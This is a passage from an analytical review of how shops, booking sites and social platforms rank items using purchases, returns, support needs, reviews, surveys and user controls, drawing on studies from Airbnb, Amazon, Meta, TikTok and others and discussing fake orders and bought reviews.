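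### After the purchase

There is little direct evidence that ranking by conversion raises returns, regret or complaints. The Digitec Galaxus test and the Expedia estimates don't cover what happens after the sale. Economists have started to study returns and search prominence together, but *Product Returns and the Value of Search Prominence* (2024) is theoretical. *Who Pays for Product Returns?* (2026), on advertising and return policies, cites earlier research on how marketing affects what customers keep. That is a related but different question, because a ranking changes which products people see as well as how a shop promotes them.

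The harm could be small and still matter. If a share *r* of sales normally comes back and a new ranking raises sales by a fraction *g*, kept sales fall if the return rate increases by more than

(1 − *r*) × *g* / (1 + *g*)

*Refunded but Rewarded* (2026), a paper on cashback fraud, cites return rates for online fashion that often exceed 30% to 40%. If the return rate rose from 35% to 36.3%, it would cancel a 2% gain in sales. A shop would need about 22,000 orders in each test group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. Large retailers take that many orders quickly, so the main obstacle is the wait for returns.

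Return rates alone would not be enough to judge a product. *Refunded but Rewarded* reviews research documenting customers who abuse generous return policies, and their returns reveal little about the product. Some marketplaces also consider other outcomes. Airbnb, for example, uses what happens after a booking in its ranking.

### Sellers who fake sales

There is more evidence that sellers manipulate purchase figures. In a practice called brushing, a merchant pays people to order its products, then sends them empty parcels. The orders raise the products' sales figures and therefore their search ranking, and the fake buyers often add good reviews. *To Brush or Not to Brush* cites an estimate by an Alibaba vice-president that 1.2 million merchants on the company's Taobao marketplace, about 17% of the total, faked 500 million transactions in 2013. He called these "only the tip of the iceberg".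 The estimate is old and comes from the company itself, but Alibaba had no obvious reason to exaggerate the fraud.

Faking an order costs a seller more than faking a click, because the seller has to send a parcel, but fewer fake orders are needed. If 30 of 1,000 viewers buy a product, 32 fake orders are enough to raise its conversion rate above product A's 6%. On an open marketplace, fake orders could affect a model like Digitec Galaxus's order model in two ways, because it uses recent sales as an input and learns to predict orders.

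*To Brush or Not to Brush* models a popular and a less popular seller competing for the top place. Making fake orders more expensive can hurt shoppers, because the popular seller then places fewer of them, while the less popular one, seeing a chance to overtake, may place more. At moderately high costs, shoppers can be worse off than if the ranking ignored sales. Unlike in the model by Milli, Pierson and Garg, the sellers' tricks don't necessarily cancel out.

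The best weight on sales therefore depends on how much it costs to fake them. In the brushing model, a platform that wants to help shoppers does best by giving sales an intermediate weight when faking them is cheap or expensive, and by ranking purely on sales when the cost is in between. This is a theoretical result for two sellers over two periods, so it doesn't provide weights that a real site could use.

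Platforms can also make their ranking methods more resistant to fake users. In *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users*, Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues (2020) designed algorithms that provably learn efficiently even when the platform doesn't know how many users are fake or which ones.

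## Marketplaces: adding cancellations, complaints and reviews

A purchase is weak evidence that the buyer will be satisfied with it later. Shops and booking sites also record cancellations, returns, complaints and reviews, and some use these records in ranking. Two of the more informative live tests come from Airbnb, where hosts rent homes to travellers.

### Why these outcomes are harder to use than clicks

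Most bookings go smoothly. Suppose 2% need help from customer support and a new ranking cuts that share by 3.7%. An A/B test would need about 550,000 bookings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If half of all bookings needed support, about 11,000 per group would be enough.

Problems also appear late. *Predicting Potential Customer Support Needs and Optimizing Search Ranking* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025) explains that an Airbnb guest may need support at any time between booking and checkout, or afterwards. Developers must therefore choose an attribution window, the number of days they wait before they treat a booking as trouble-free. A longer window catches more problems, but it keeps the most recent bookings out of the training data and delays test results. With a 60-day window, the results of a two-week test would be complete about 74 days after it began, whereas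 Weiss and colleagues could compare orders at Digitec Galaxus after 12 days.

Refunds add a second delay to the one between click and purchase. On any given day, some clicks that haven't yet led to orders will still do so, and some completed orders will later be refunded. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) presents TESLA, a method that predicts purchases net of refunds and allows for both delays. Earlier methods corrected only for late purchases, or used refunds only in offline training.

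The ranking is also only one cause of what happens after a booking. Kim and colleagues found that same-day bookings tend to need more support than others, and that a new guest staying with a new host is more likely to need it because neither knows how Airbnb works. A ranking can put a host who answers messages quickly higher on the list, but it can't change the guest or the date.

### Airbnb's prediction of support needs

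Airbnb already ranked homes by a weighted sum of predicted events, including clicks, booking requests and cancellations. Kim and colleagues added a term for support needs in five steps:

1. They labelled past bookings by whether they had needed support. They trained on a year of bookings and tested on those from the following three weeks, using only bookings whose attribution window had closed.
2. They trained a neural network on information about the guest, the home, the host and the search filters. Training rewarded the network for giving a higher score to a booking that needed support than to one that didn't.
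3. They converted the network's score *f* into a probability, *p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*wf* − *b*)), choosing *w* and *b* to fit the data. This calibration was necessary because the training had taught the network only to put bookings in the right order.
4. They changed the ranking score to: current score + *α* × log(1 − *p*).
5. They tried different values of *α* on a week of past searches, then tested a few of them on live users.

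The network reached an AUC of about 0.73. Given a random booking that needed support and a random one that didn't, it scores the first higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that needed seven times as much computation did hardly any better, so Airbnb kept the smaller one.

The AUC may overstate how much the network can help a ranking, because it compares bookings from different searches. Some of the network's success comes from facts such as a same-day arrival, which are the same for every home in a search. These facts help reorder the homes only if they affect some more than others, for example if a same-day arrival is riskier with a slow host.

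When *α* is 1, the added term lowers a home's score by 0.01 if the predicted chance of a support case is 1%, by 0.22 if it is 20%, and by 0.69 if it is 50%. Subtracting the probability itself would lower the score by 0.01, 0.20 and 0.50. The logarithm makes little difference for most homes but penalises the riskiest ones more heavily. Kim and colleagues found that the logarithm gave a better trade-off in the offline tests.

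Those tests measured how high each ranking placed the home that the guest had booked and how high it placed homes with a low predicted risk. Raising *α* worsened the first measure and improved the second. The live test showed the same conflict, since larger values of *α* reduced both total bookings and bookings that needed support. The value that Airbnb launched cut bookings needing support by 3.7% and host cancellations by 2.7%, without reducing overall bookings.

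#### How much the reduction cost

A small *α* can reduce support cases with almost no loss of bookings, even though a large one loses many. If the existing ranking is close to the one that brings the most bookings, the loss grows roughly with the square of the change in ranking, because the ranking is near a maximum. The fall in support cases grows roughly in proportion to the change. For example, if one value of *α* cut support cases by 4% and bookings by 0.1%, doubling it might cut support cases by 8% and bookings by 0.4%. A platform that has optimised only for conversion may therefore be able to reduce complaints at first while losing few bookings.

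Kim and colleagues do not give the length of the test, the number of bookings or any confidence intervals, so the result doesn't rule out a small loss of bookings. Suppose again that 2% of bookings need support. In a million bookings, a 3.7% reduction in support cases would prevent 740 of them, while a 0.1% fall in bookings, which a test could easily miss, would mean 1,000 fewer bookings. Airbnb might still prefer that outcome, since a ruined holiday does more harm than a missed booking.

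The added term may also have disadvantaged new hosts. If they are more likely to need support, it will tend to push them down the list, where they get fewer chances to gain experience. The paper reports no results for new hosts.

The test also did not measure satisfaction. Kim and colleagues write that they believe fewer support cases can improve it. That is plausible, especially for host cancellations, which leave a guest without the home they booked. But some unhappy guests never contact support, and others contact it with a harmless question. As with returns, a company could also reduce cases by making support harder to reach. That can't explain this result if both groups had the same access to support, but it would be a risk if Airbnb made reducing support cases a company-wide target.

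### One model trained on several others

The support term added one more weight to a formula that already had many. *Multi-objective Learning to Rank by Model Distillation* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2024), by another Airbnb team, describes the problems that many weights cause. Staff had to tune one set of weights for training the models and another for combining their predictions. Weights that suited one version of the models might not suit the next, and even retraining the same model could upset the balance between objectives.

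The team's solution was distillation, which means training one model to imitate others. The method works as follows:

1. Train a model for each objective, such as bookings, guest cancellations, host cancellations and rejections by hosts.
2. For every home in a past search, combine these models' scores in a weighted sum. The result is called a soft label.
3. Train a single new model on a mixture of the soft label and the actual booking. In Airbnb's tests, the best mixture was 80% soft label and 20% booking.
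4. Use only the new model to rank homes for guests.

Airbnb trained the first-step models together as a multi-task network and took the second-step weights from its existing system.

Soft labels help with rare outcomes because every home gets one. Suppose a search returned three homes and the guest booked the first. The booking record gives them labels of 1, 0 and 0, so the model can't learn whether the second home was better than the third. If the soft labels are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the mixture gives 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16. The booked home still comes first, but the second home, which the older models scored highest, is close behind.

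In a three-week A/B test, the new model raised bookings by 0.37% compared with Airbnb's existing multi-task system. The p-value was 0.02, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06% to 0.68%. All the secondary outcomes were neutral. The test suggests that a better way of combining objectives can increase conversion without making other outcomes noticeably worse. It doesn't show that guests had fewer problems after booking, and it may have missed small changes in rare outcomes.

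Airbnb simplified the method further by training each new version on the previous version's scores and on recent bookings, without the separate models. Offline accuracy was almost unchanged, and a live test found no significant differences. The soft labels also made retraining more consistent. When Tang and colleagues repeatedly trained the same model from different random starting points, a measure of how much the search results changed fell from 77% to 36% with soft labels.

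This simplification may have a drawback for users, because the ranking model no longer learns from new cancellations or complaints, only from new bookings and an older model's outputs. Those outputs can reflect a host's current record if it is among the older model's inputs, but what that model learned about which hosts cause trouble stays fixed. If hosts found a new way to attract bookings that later went wrong, the ranking model would learn from the bookings but not from the problems. Tang and colleagues tested only two rounds of this process online and planned more tests to check that the knowledge was not gradually lost. They note that the separate models can be restored at any time.

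### Amazon's search page and spending over 12 weeks

An online shop can also look for signs of satisfaction in what customers do over the following months. Lahiri, Jumde and colleagues (2026) describe one such attempt at Amazon in *Design and Evaluation of Whole-Page Experience Optimization for E-commerce Search*. The system arranges pages of search results that mix ordinary results with themed blocks such as "Trending Now". It scores each possible layout by a weighted sum of predicted revenue, the predicted chance that the customer won't abandon the page, and a measure the paper calls user satisfaction.

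That measure is narrower than its name suggests. It applies to searches that name a brand, such as "Nike shoes", and gives the share of the page that that brand's products take up. Larger images and products in more important parts of the page count for more.

Lahiri and colleagues compared two ways of weighting the parts of the page. One used clicks and gave weights of 0.60 to the top, 0.25 to the middle and 0.15 to the bottom. The other estimated how much a brand match in each part raised the customer's spending over the next 12 weeks, and gave weights of 0.63, 0.37 and zero. For this estimate, they compared customers who ran the same search on the same day from the same delivery area but saw pages of different quality, and adjusted for the customers' past behaviour and short-term purchases. The estimate is sound only if the remaining differences between the pages were effectively random.

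Amazon tested both versions worldwide for a month against a control with no satisfaction measure:

| Metric | Weights based on clicks | Weights based on 12-week spending |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +0.04% | +0.05% |
| Long-term revenue | −0.001% | +0.005% |
| Click-through rate in search | +0.02% | +0.02% |

All the changes were statistically significant but tiny. For every million dollars of long-term revenue, the spending-based version added $50 and the click-based version lost $10. The paper does not explain how long-term revenue was measured in a one-month test. Its abstract also reports a 1.86% improvement in brand relevance that is missing from the detailed results.

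The comparison with the control can't isolate the effect of the satisfaction measure, because both new versions also used extra information about how well each block matched the search. The two new versions differed only in their weights, so comparing them with each other is more informative. The difference between them suggests that weights based on later spending lead to slightly more later revenue than weights based on clicks.

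None of this establishes that customers were more satisfied. A customer may come back and spend more because they found the right shoes, or because they have to replace a new kettle that broke after two months. Returns, ratings or a survey would help to distinguish these cases, but the paper reports none of them. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work on product search at other shops that included quality, ratings and returns among its objectives.

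### Reviews that sellers can buy

Reviews seem to fill this gap, because buyers write them after using the product. Tang and colleagues simulated a bonus for highly rated homes. Adding the bonus directly to the ranking score made the placement of booked homes 0.5% worse by their measure, while adding it to the soft labels made it only 0.1% worse for about the same share of highly rated homes. Airbnb had never used this bonus in its live system, and the bonus would help guests only if the ratings were honest.

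Many Amazon reviews were not genuine. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studied private Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers. In 2020 the researchers found about 23 such groups on an average day, with about 16,000 members each. A seller posted a picture of a product, and a reviewer bought it on Amazon, left a five-star review and then received a full refund through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, sellers also paid reviewers cash, averaging $6.24.

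To avoid detection, sellers asked reviewers to search Amazon for certain keywords, find the product in the results and buy it, rather than sending them a link. They also asked reviewers to wait ten days before posting and to write detailed reviews with photographs.

One paid reviewer can therefore distort several signals at once. The reviewer clicks on the product in a search, buys it and gives it five stars, and probably doesn't return it, having already got the money back. In the invented shop, product B ranked above product A by kept sales minus returns. If A's seller paid 220 people for every 10,000 genuine views to buy the product and keep it, A would overtake B. Its conversion rate would rise from 6% to 8% and its return rate would fall from 30% to 22%, although genuine buyers would return it as often as before. A shop that combined conversion, returns and ratings would see all three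 improve.

#### Who gains from buying reviews

He and colleagues show why the trade in fake reviews can favour poor products. If a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, one fake review costs the seller about $19.40, which covers the product itself, sales tax, and fees to PayPal and Amazon. Each genuine sale earns $8 after Amazon's 8% commission, so the review pays for itself if it brings 2.4 extra sales. If a better version costs $20 to make and sells at the same price, a review costs about $24.40 and each genuine sale earns $3, so the seller needs 8.1 extra sales.

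There is also an argument that fake reviews could be harmless. A good new product may struggle to sell because it has no reviews. A few bought ones could work like an advertisement, attracting buyers who would like the product and leave honest praise. If this usually happened, ratings should stay high after the seller stopped buying reviews.

Research assistants working with Sherry He and colleagues identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers on Facebook between October 2019 and June 2020. The team followed these products' reviews, prices, sales and search positions on Amazon, along with the reviews of 2,714 competing products. Few of the recruiting sellers' products were new, and their average rating before the first Facebook post that the team saw was 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for products in the same search results. Earlier fake reviews may have raised that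 4.4 average.

After recruitment began, the number of reviews per week roughly doubled and the average weekly rating rose by about 0.11 stars, though the rise in ratings faded within two to four weeks. Sales increased from around 16 units a week to roughly 20. The products also moved up in search results, and they had lost little of that gain two months after recruitment ended, even though their sales had fallen.

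Many sellers cut prices or advertised at the same time, so these changes alone don't show the effect of the reviews. Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in March 2020 allowed a better test. Seventy-four products had begun recruiting reviewers around that time, and their sellers gained little from it. He and colleagues compared them with products that had recruited at other times, matching the two groups on age and past reviews. On Amazon's best-seller list, where 1 is the top, the products that had recruited at other times had position numbers about 31% lower relative to those of the 74. This is good evidence that the reviews raised sales, although the comparison group was small.

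Once recruitment stopped, average ratings fell below their starting level and the share of one-star reviews rose. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when they began recruiting, more than 20% of new ratings were one-star two months after recruitment stopped. The share rose partly because the paid five-star reviews had stopped. Some buyers may also have given one star to correct a rating they thought was too high. Neither explanation supports the view that these were good products that needed early reviews to start selling. In the journal version, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) conclude that mostly low-quality products use the practice.

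Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on these products. The deletions seem to have been well targeted, but half of them came more than 53 days after the review appeared, and most campaigns lasted less than a month. A label showing that the reviewer had bought the product did not help identify fake reviews, because 98% of the deleted reviews had one. He et al. suggest that Amazon could also lower the search position of products that buy reviews, which it did not appear to be doing.

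Sellers in these groups did not seem to attack their rivals. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024) reports that researchers watching the groups saw sellers buy only positive reviews. One reason may be that a seller who wanted a bad review of a competitor's product would have to buy the product at full price.

#### What fake reviews cost shoppers

Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, measured the harm in an experiment with 10,000 British adults. Participants chose one of five equally priced products, such as headphones, on a website made to look like Amazon, and had a chance to win it. The consumer organisation Which? had tested the products and rated one "Don't Buy". With honest reviews, about one person in ten chose that product. Inflated star ratings raised that share by 5.8 percentage points, and fake written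 reviews added about 6 more.

A separate group of 1,000 people with full and accurate information stated how much they would pay for each product. Based on their answers, the stars and written reviews together cost shoppers about 12 cents for every dollar spent. Unlike the Expedia estimates, this figure doesn't assume that people value whatever they choose. But it comes from a setting in which everyone in the affected groups saw a bad product with fake reviews, and price gave no clue to quality. A warning with tips on spotting fake reviews reduced the loss by 44%. Frequent online shoppers were more easily misled than others, so experience alone may not solve the problem.

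The estimated loss across a whole market is smaller. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, combined data on about 1,500 products that bought reviews with a model of how shoppers choose. They put the net loss at about $0.24, or 1% of the median purchase price. In the model, sellers who bought reviews raised their prices, while honest sellers cut theirs to compete, which offset some of the harm. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* reports an average sales gain of 27.2% for sellers who bought reviews and a loss of 4.4% for honest ones. Shoppers had a reasonable idea of how common fake reviews were, but were poor at telling which products had them.

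It is less clear whether Amazon would gain by removing fake reviews. In the 2024 draft, the platform would lose a little revenue if all fake reviews and the resulting mistrust disappeared. The later version, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025), concludes that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform, though it still finds limits to the platform's incentive to police them. Because the estimate changed sign between drafts, it is weak evidence that Amazon would remove fake reviews out of self-interest.

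Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned the sale and purchase of fake reviews, with penalties of up to almost $52,000 per violation. These penalties may be difficult to collect from sellers outside the United States. He et al. found US trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products they studied, and 84% of those products came from sellers in China.

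## What surveys and user controls measure

In a survey, the platform chooses whom to ask, what to ask and when, whereas reviews come from whoever decides to write one, including people paid to do so. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish surveys about one item, such as "Is this post worth your time?", from surveys about someone's whole experience or general opinions. They treat user controls, such as "not interested" or a list of muted words, as a third kind of feedback. Controls are always available, so some people use them far more than others. Surveys typically appear at random on a small fraction of views, so their answers are more representative than likes or reports.

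Their 2024 workshop paper is the fullest account of how platforms use direct feedback, but outsiders can check only part of it. The organisers drafted 20 propositions, and the 18 participants spent eight hours revising them. Jonathan Stray, one of the organisers, said in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024) that the discussion was off the record. The paper lists public evidence for the propositions where it exists, much of it from leaked Facebook documents. Other claims rest on what unnamed participants reported about their own companies.

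### From a few answers to a score for every item

Very few views produce an answer. At the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, a survey appears on about 0.5% of views and fewer than 2% of those surveys get a response, according to Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*. A million views therefore yield fewer than 100 answers. Platforms fill the gap with predictions:

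1. They show a question on a small, ideally random, sample of views.
2. They estimate how likely each person was to answer, and give more weight to answers from people who rarely do.
3. They train a model to predict the answer from information about the user and the item.
4. They multiply the predicted answer by a weight and add it to the ranking score, including for people who have never seen a survey.

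Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using item surveys. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes all four steps at TikTok, which asks people whether they liked a recent video and whether a video is appropriate for the platform. For the second step, TikTok trained a separate model to predict the probability *p* that someone will submit an answer, and it weights each answer by 1/*p*.

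Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 keen users and 1,000 reluctant ones:

| | Answers | "I don't like it" | Weight of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen users | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Reluctant users | 20 | 8 | 50 |

Weighting raises the share of negative answers from 23% to 30%. The weighted figure is correct if the 20 reluctant users who answered are typical of the 980 who didn't. If reluctant users answer mainly when something annoys them, weighting makes the estimate worse. Weighting also makes the estimate noisier, because one reluctant user changing their answer moves it by 2.5 percentage points.

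At TikTok, the weighting raised the AUC of the satisfaction predictions from 0.742 to 0.766. It helped most in the quarter of cases where an answer was least likely. But with an improved network design, the weights raised the AUC only from 0.7720 to 0.7722. These figures come from surveys that people answered, so they don't measure how well the model predicts the opinions of people who never respond. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may answer at random.

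The timing of a survey can also exclude people. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so that the answer reflects a real viewing experience. This leaves out people who dislike a video enough to swipe away sooner.

### How much a weak prediction is worth

One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with actual answers, though some did better. A correlation of 0.2 means that the predictions account for 4% of the variation in answers (0.2 squared).

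Such a model predicts the answer for a single post poorly. If it rates a post two standard deviations above average, the expected answer is only 0.4 standard deviations above average. But ranking lets a platform choose from many posts. If scores are normally distributed, the top prediction among 1,000 posts is about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the expected answer for that post is about 0.65 above, a level that roughly a quarter of posts exceed. Even a weak model can therefore produce a worthwhile improvement, provided its errors aren't concentrated among the posts it rates highest.

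The correlation may be weak partly because the answers are noisy, since the same person might answer differently an hour later. If half the variation in answers were such noise, a perfect prediction of people's opinions would correlate with their answers at only 0.71, and the model's correlation of 0.2 with the answers would imply a correlation of 0.28 with the opinions.

Several platforms also found that the same model worked better for some users or subjects (such as cats or politics) than for others. A single ranking weight would therefore give too much influence to some predictions and too little to others.

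### Choosing a question means choosing an objective

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can change the answers. Workshop participants reported that asking people whether a post angers them often gets quite different results from asking whether it would anger others.

Several participants also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is a low bar, so it barely separates good posts from excellent ones. YouTube responded in 2018 with a scale of "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Four of the five options are positive, which spreads out the favourable answers but leaves only one option for all bad videos.

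A better scale still measures only the question that the platform chose to ask. Whether someone liked a video concerns how they felt while watching. "Worth your time" invites them to think about what else they could have done, and "good for the world" asks about effects on other people. Intent to return is about the future, and may depend on habit or on wanting to know how a story ends. The invented figures below show the percentage of viewers who say yes to each question:

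| Post | Liked it | Worth the time | Good for the world | Would come back for more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank compilation | 90 | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| Guide to fixing a tap | 70 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Report on a local flood | 40 | 70 | 90 | 50 |
| Part three of a drama serial | 80 | 60 | 40 | 95 |

Ranking by each question puts a different post first, even though everyone answers honestly and the predictions are accurate. We couldn't determine which order is right by collecting more data.

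An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 found that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% to 2%, were less likely than average to be rated "good for the world" and more likely to be rated "bad for the world". Former employees have claimed that Facebook chose to ask users whether posts were good for the world because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention. This may be a sensible way to find a question that helps detect harmful posts. But if staff chose the question because its answers correlated with their existing measures, the answers are not independent evidence that users share the company's judgement.

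People's intentions may also differ from their behavior. Several platforms reported that at least one of their predicted survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but others did not. The result depended on the survey's wording and on how the platform defined retention.

### How a predicted answer can be over-optimised

Once a platform ranks by predicted survey answers, those predictions become a proxy metric, and the ranking will favour posts that the prediction model overrates. Many of these models use engagement data as an input, so a sensational post with thousands of likes may get a high predicted rating even if nobody has answered a survey about it.

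Actual survey answers can also become more positive without users being better served. Kuaishou's survey can appear seven seconds into a video, so ranking by the answers could reward videos with a strong opening and a disappointing end. Creators could start making more videos like this by copying ones that did well, even if they didn't know about the survey.

A platform can tell these two problems apart if it keeps surveying people at random. Suppose the predicted share of satisfied viewers rises from 70% to 80% in a year. If only 70% of viewers in new surveys say they are satisfied, the ranking is exploiting errors in the model, and retraining on the new answers should help. If 80% say they are satisfied, but no more people than before say the next day that they are glad they watched, the problem is the survey question, and collecting more answers to it won't help. The next-day question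 is useful as a check only while the platform doesn't use the answers for ranking.

Li and colleagues at Kuaishou compared their survey answers with viewers' behaviour. Viewers who said they were dissatisfied with a video had interacted with it less than they usually did, and satisfied viewers had interacted more. This suggests that the answers aren't random, but a survey that agreed perfectly with likes and watch time would provide no new information.

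### Opinions of the whole platform

Surveys about a person's whole experience work best when they ask about something specific. Meta's TRIPS survey asked people whether they had encountered bullying, nudity, misinformation or other problems in the previous seven days. Changes to ranking can directly affect how people answer, for example by demoting posts that contain nudity. In 2020 Instagram found that recent changes had made the bullying people reported less severe, though not less common.

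Participants agreed that most ranking changes do not affect satisfaction with a platform as a whole enough to measure. An internal Facebook document from 2020 described sentiment metrics as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". For broader outcomes such as well-being and polarisation, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the typical effect of a ranking change is below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months.

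A test needs about 6,300 survey answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 to detect one of 0.01. If 2% of people respond, detecting the smaller effect would require sending the survey to nearly eight million people per group.

A test that finds no change may have missed an important one. A 1% average change could be a 10% change for a tenth of users, and tests that compare users don't measure how publishers respond to a new ranking. One platform recommended asking users about a single session as a compromise. Some platforms ask at the start of the next session, which leaves out anyone who found the previous session so bad that they never came back.

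### Who uses controls, and why

Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few per cent of users actively used controls other than "follow". Stray put the figure at 1% or 2%.

How many people use a control can depend heavily on its default setting, so low use doesn't mean that people are content with what they get. An internal Meta document, quoted in a 2023 court case, compared two ways of letting people hide the number of likes on posts. When the setting was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on, while 35% left it on when it was on by default. Changing the default made the share of people using the setting nearly 50 times as large, so neither figure is a good measure of what people prefer.

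People use controls more when they are visible. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold through measures such as showing a control on every item. Stray notes that people use the small "X" on Facebook and Instagram posts considerably more than other controls. He says clicks on it correlate strongly with what people say about a post when asked, and are much cheaper to collect than survey answers.

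Some people use controls to train their feeds. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), an interview study, found that "not interested" was the most common form of deliberate feedback, used by 21 participants. People also liked posts or followed accounts to tell the algorithm what they wanted, so a like can be a control as well as a reaction. Others try to influence what everyone else sees. The workshop paper cites a 2019 study of Twitter users who reported posts or accounts to benefit themselves or a cause. Some platforms limit how much these signals count and have explored trust scores for users, which could determine whether a report demotes a post immediately or sends it to a human reviewer.

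### What happens after "not interested"

The largest study of user controls on real accounts is Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022), for which 22,722 volunteers shared data on their use of YouTube and 2,757 participants answered a survey. The data covered about 568 million recommendations between December 2021 and June 2022, according to infoDOCKET's *YouTube's 'Dislike' Button Doesn't Do What You Think* (2022). Mozilla and researchers at the University of Exeter used a machine-learning model to measure how similar videos were and so test whether the controls changed later recommendations.

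Engadget reported that YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" control prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. Similarity is an imperfect guide to what people don't want, because someone may reject one badly made cooking video and still want others. But many participants also felt that the controls didn't change their recommendations at all. The figures describe YouTube four years ago.

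Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, used automated accounts and found a much larger effect on TikTok. To get TikTok to recommend a topic, they had an account watch every video about it, then copied its viewing history to new accounts that behaved differently from one another. In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them and 16% for accounts that skipped them. For accounts that watched each one and then pressed "not interested", the share was 4.75%, which was not significantly different from the share for an account with no history.

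The team then ran five experiments on each of three topics. Some accounts rejected 200 videos' worth of recommendations, then started watching the topic again. The last two columns count the runs in which these accounts saw significantly more of the topic than matching accounts that kept rejecting it.

| Topic | "Not interested" worked better than skipping | Topic came back after skipping | Topic came back after "not interested" |
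|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

If a user asks to see less of a topic and it later returns to their feed, whether that is a fault depends on why they watched it again, which viewing records may not show. Someone who starts watching cooking videos again may have changed their mind, and would be annoyed if the feed ignored this. Someone trying to give up gambling may watch a betting video on impulse and then get more of them, despite their earlier request.

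The result may differ from Mozilla's partly because of how often people press the button. The automated accounts rejected every video they recognised as on the topic. Few real users would be so persistent, especially as TikTok hides the button in the share menu or behind a long press. Kaplan and colleagues stress that their results don't contradict users who say the button doesn't work for them.

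### Topic lists and plain-language controls

Newer controls let people describe what they want. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" lists the system's inferred interests in ordinary words and lets users add or remove interests. According to *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026), Meta stores these edits separately from its own inferences and gives them priority until the user changes them. This should reduce the problem seen on TikTok, where renewed viewing could override an earlier request.

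When 393 users reviewed their lists, they rated about 88.5% of the interests as accurate. Meta also randomly assigned users to versions of the system with successive parts removed. Removing the search for videos on a newly added interest reduced same-day delivery by 13.7 percentage points, removing reserved places near the top of the feed reduced it by 11.1 points, and removing the extra ranking score reduced it by 8.7. The size of each reduction depends on the order in which the parts were removed, but the test is good evidence that adding an interest changes the feed.

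Among people who go on to watch more than ten videos, Guo and colleagues count a new interest as served if at least one matching video appears later that day. This is limited evidence that people get what they hoped for, since it doesn't measure whether anyone enjoyed the video.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, tested another Meta system for several months on adults in the United States and Canada. When someone gives feedback on a post, a language model offers specific reasons to choose from, such as its subject or style. A second model then removes or re-ranks posts to match the person's stated preferences. One group got only the new options, and another got the full system:

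| Change from the existing feed | New options only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the feedback interface | +3.30% | +2.90% |
| Posts dismissed | +0.68% (not significant) | −1.70% |
| Posts disliked | −0.13% (not significant) | −2.74% |
| Viewing of new interests | −0.029% (not significant) | +0.16% |

People gave more feedback when the buttons were better, but the feed improved only when the ranking used that feedback. Dismissals didn't fall in the first group, which helps rule out the explanation that people were using the new options instead of dismissing posts.

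A drop in dismissals and dislikes is an incomplete measure of satisfaction. Xu and colleagues at Meta trained the re-ranking model partly on the same kinds of actions, and they report no survey of whether people preferred the new feed. They acknowledge that people who rarely use controls will mostly get the ordinary ranking. The test covered only one-tap options, so it gives no evidence about the typed and spoken requests the system also accepts.

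## Feed experiments that add surveys and quality scores

A platform can measure the effect of a new signal by adding it to the ranking score for a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. Most such experiments start from a feed that already ranks posts by predicted engagement. This baseline is hard to beat on time spent and retention, because engagement ranking does far better on both than listing the newest posts first.

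### Predicted engagement against newest first

Cunningham and colleagues collected the public results. In each test, a random group received a feed in roughly chronological order.

| Test | Length | Change compared with the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 10 days | Time spent −3%, and still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | Time spent −20% |
| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | Time spent −10% |
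| Twitter, group set up in 2016 | Years | Posts seen per day −38% |

Several platforms at the workshop also keep a long-term group of users on a chronological feed. They reported that these users spend much less time on the service and return less often, and that the gap lasts for months or years. The effect on retention is better evidence that ranking benefits users than the effect on time spent, because a gripping feed can keep people longer than they want to stay.

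The ranked feeds in these tests were the companies' full systems, including quality scores, so the results don't isolate the effect of predicting engagement. The chronological feeds usually kept some quality filters and rules about variety. The tests also measured only the people reading the feed. If everyone had switched feeds, creators might have posted different things and friends might have replied less.

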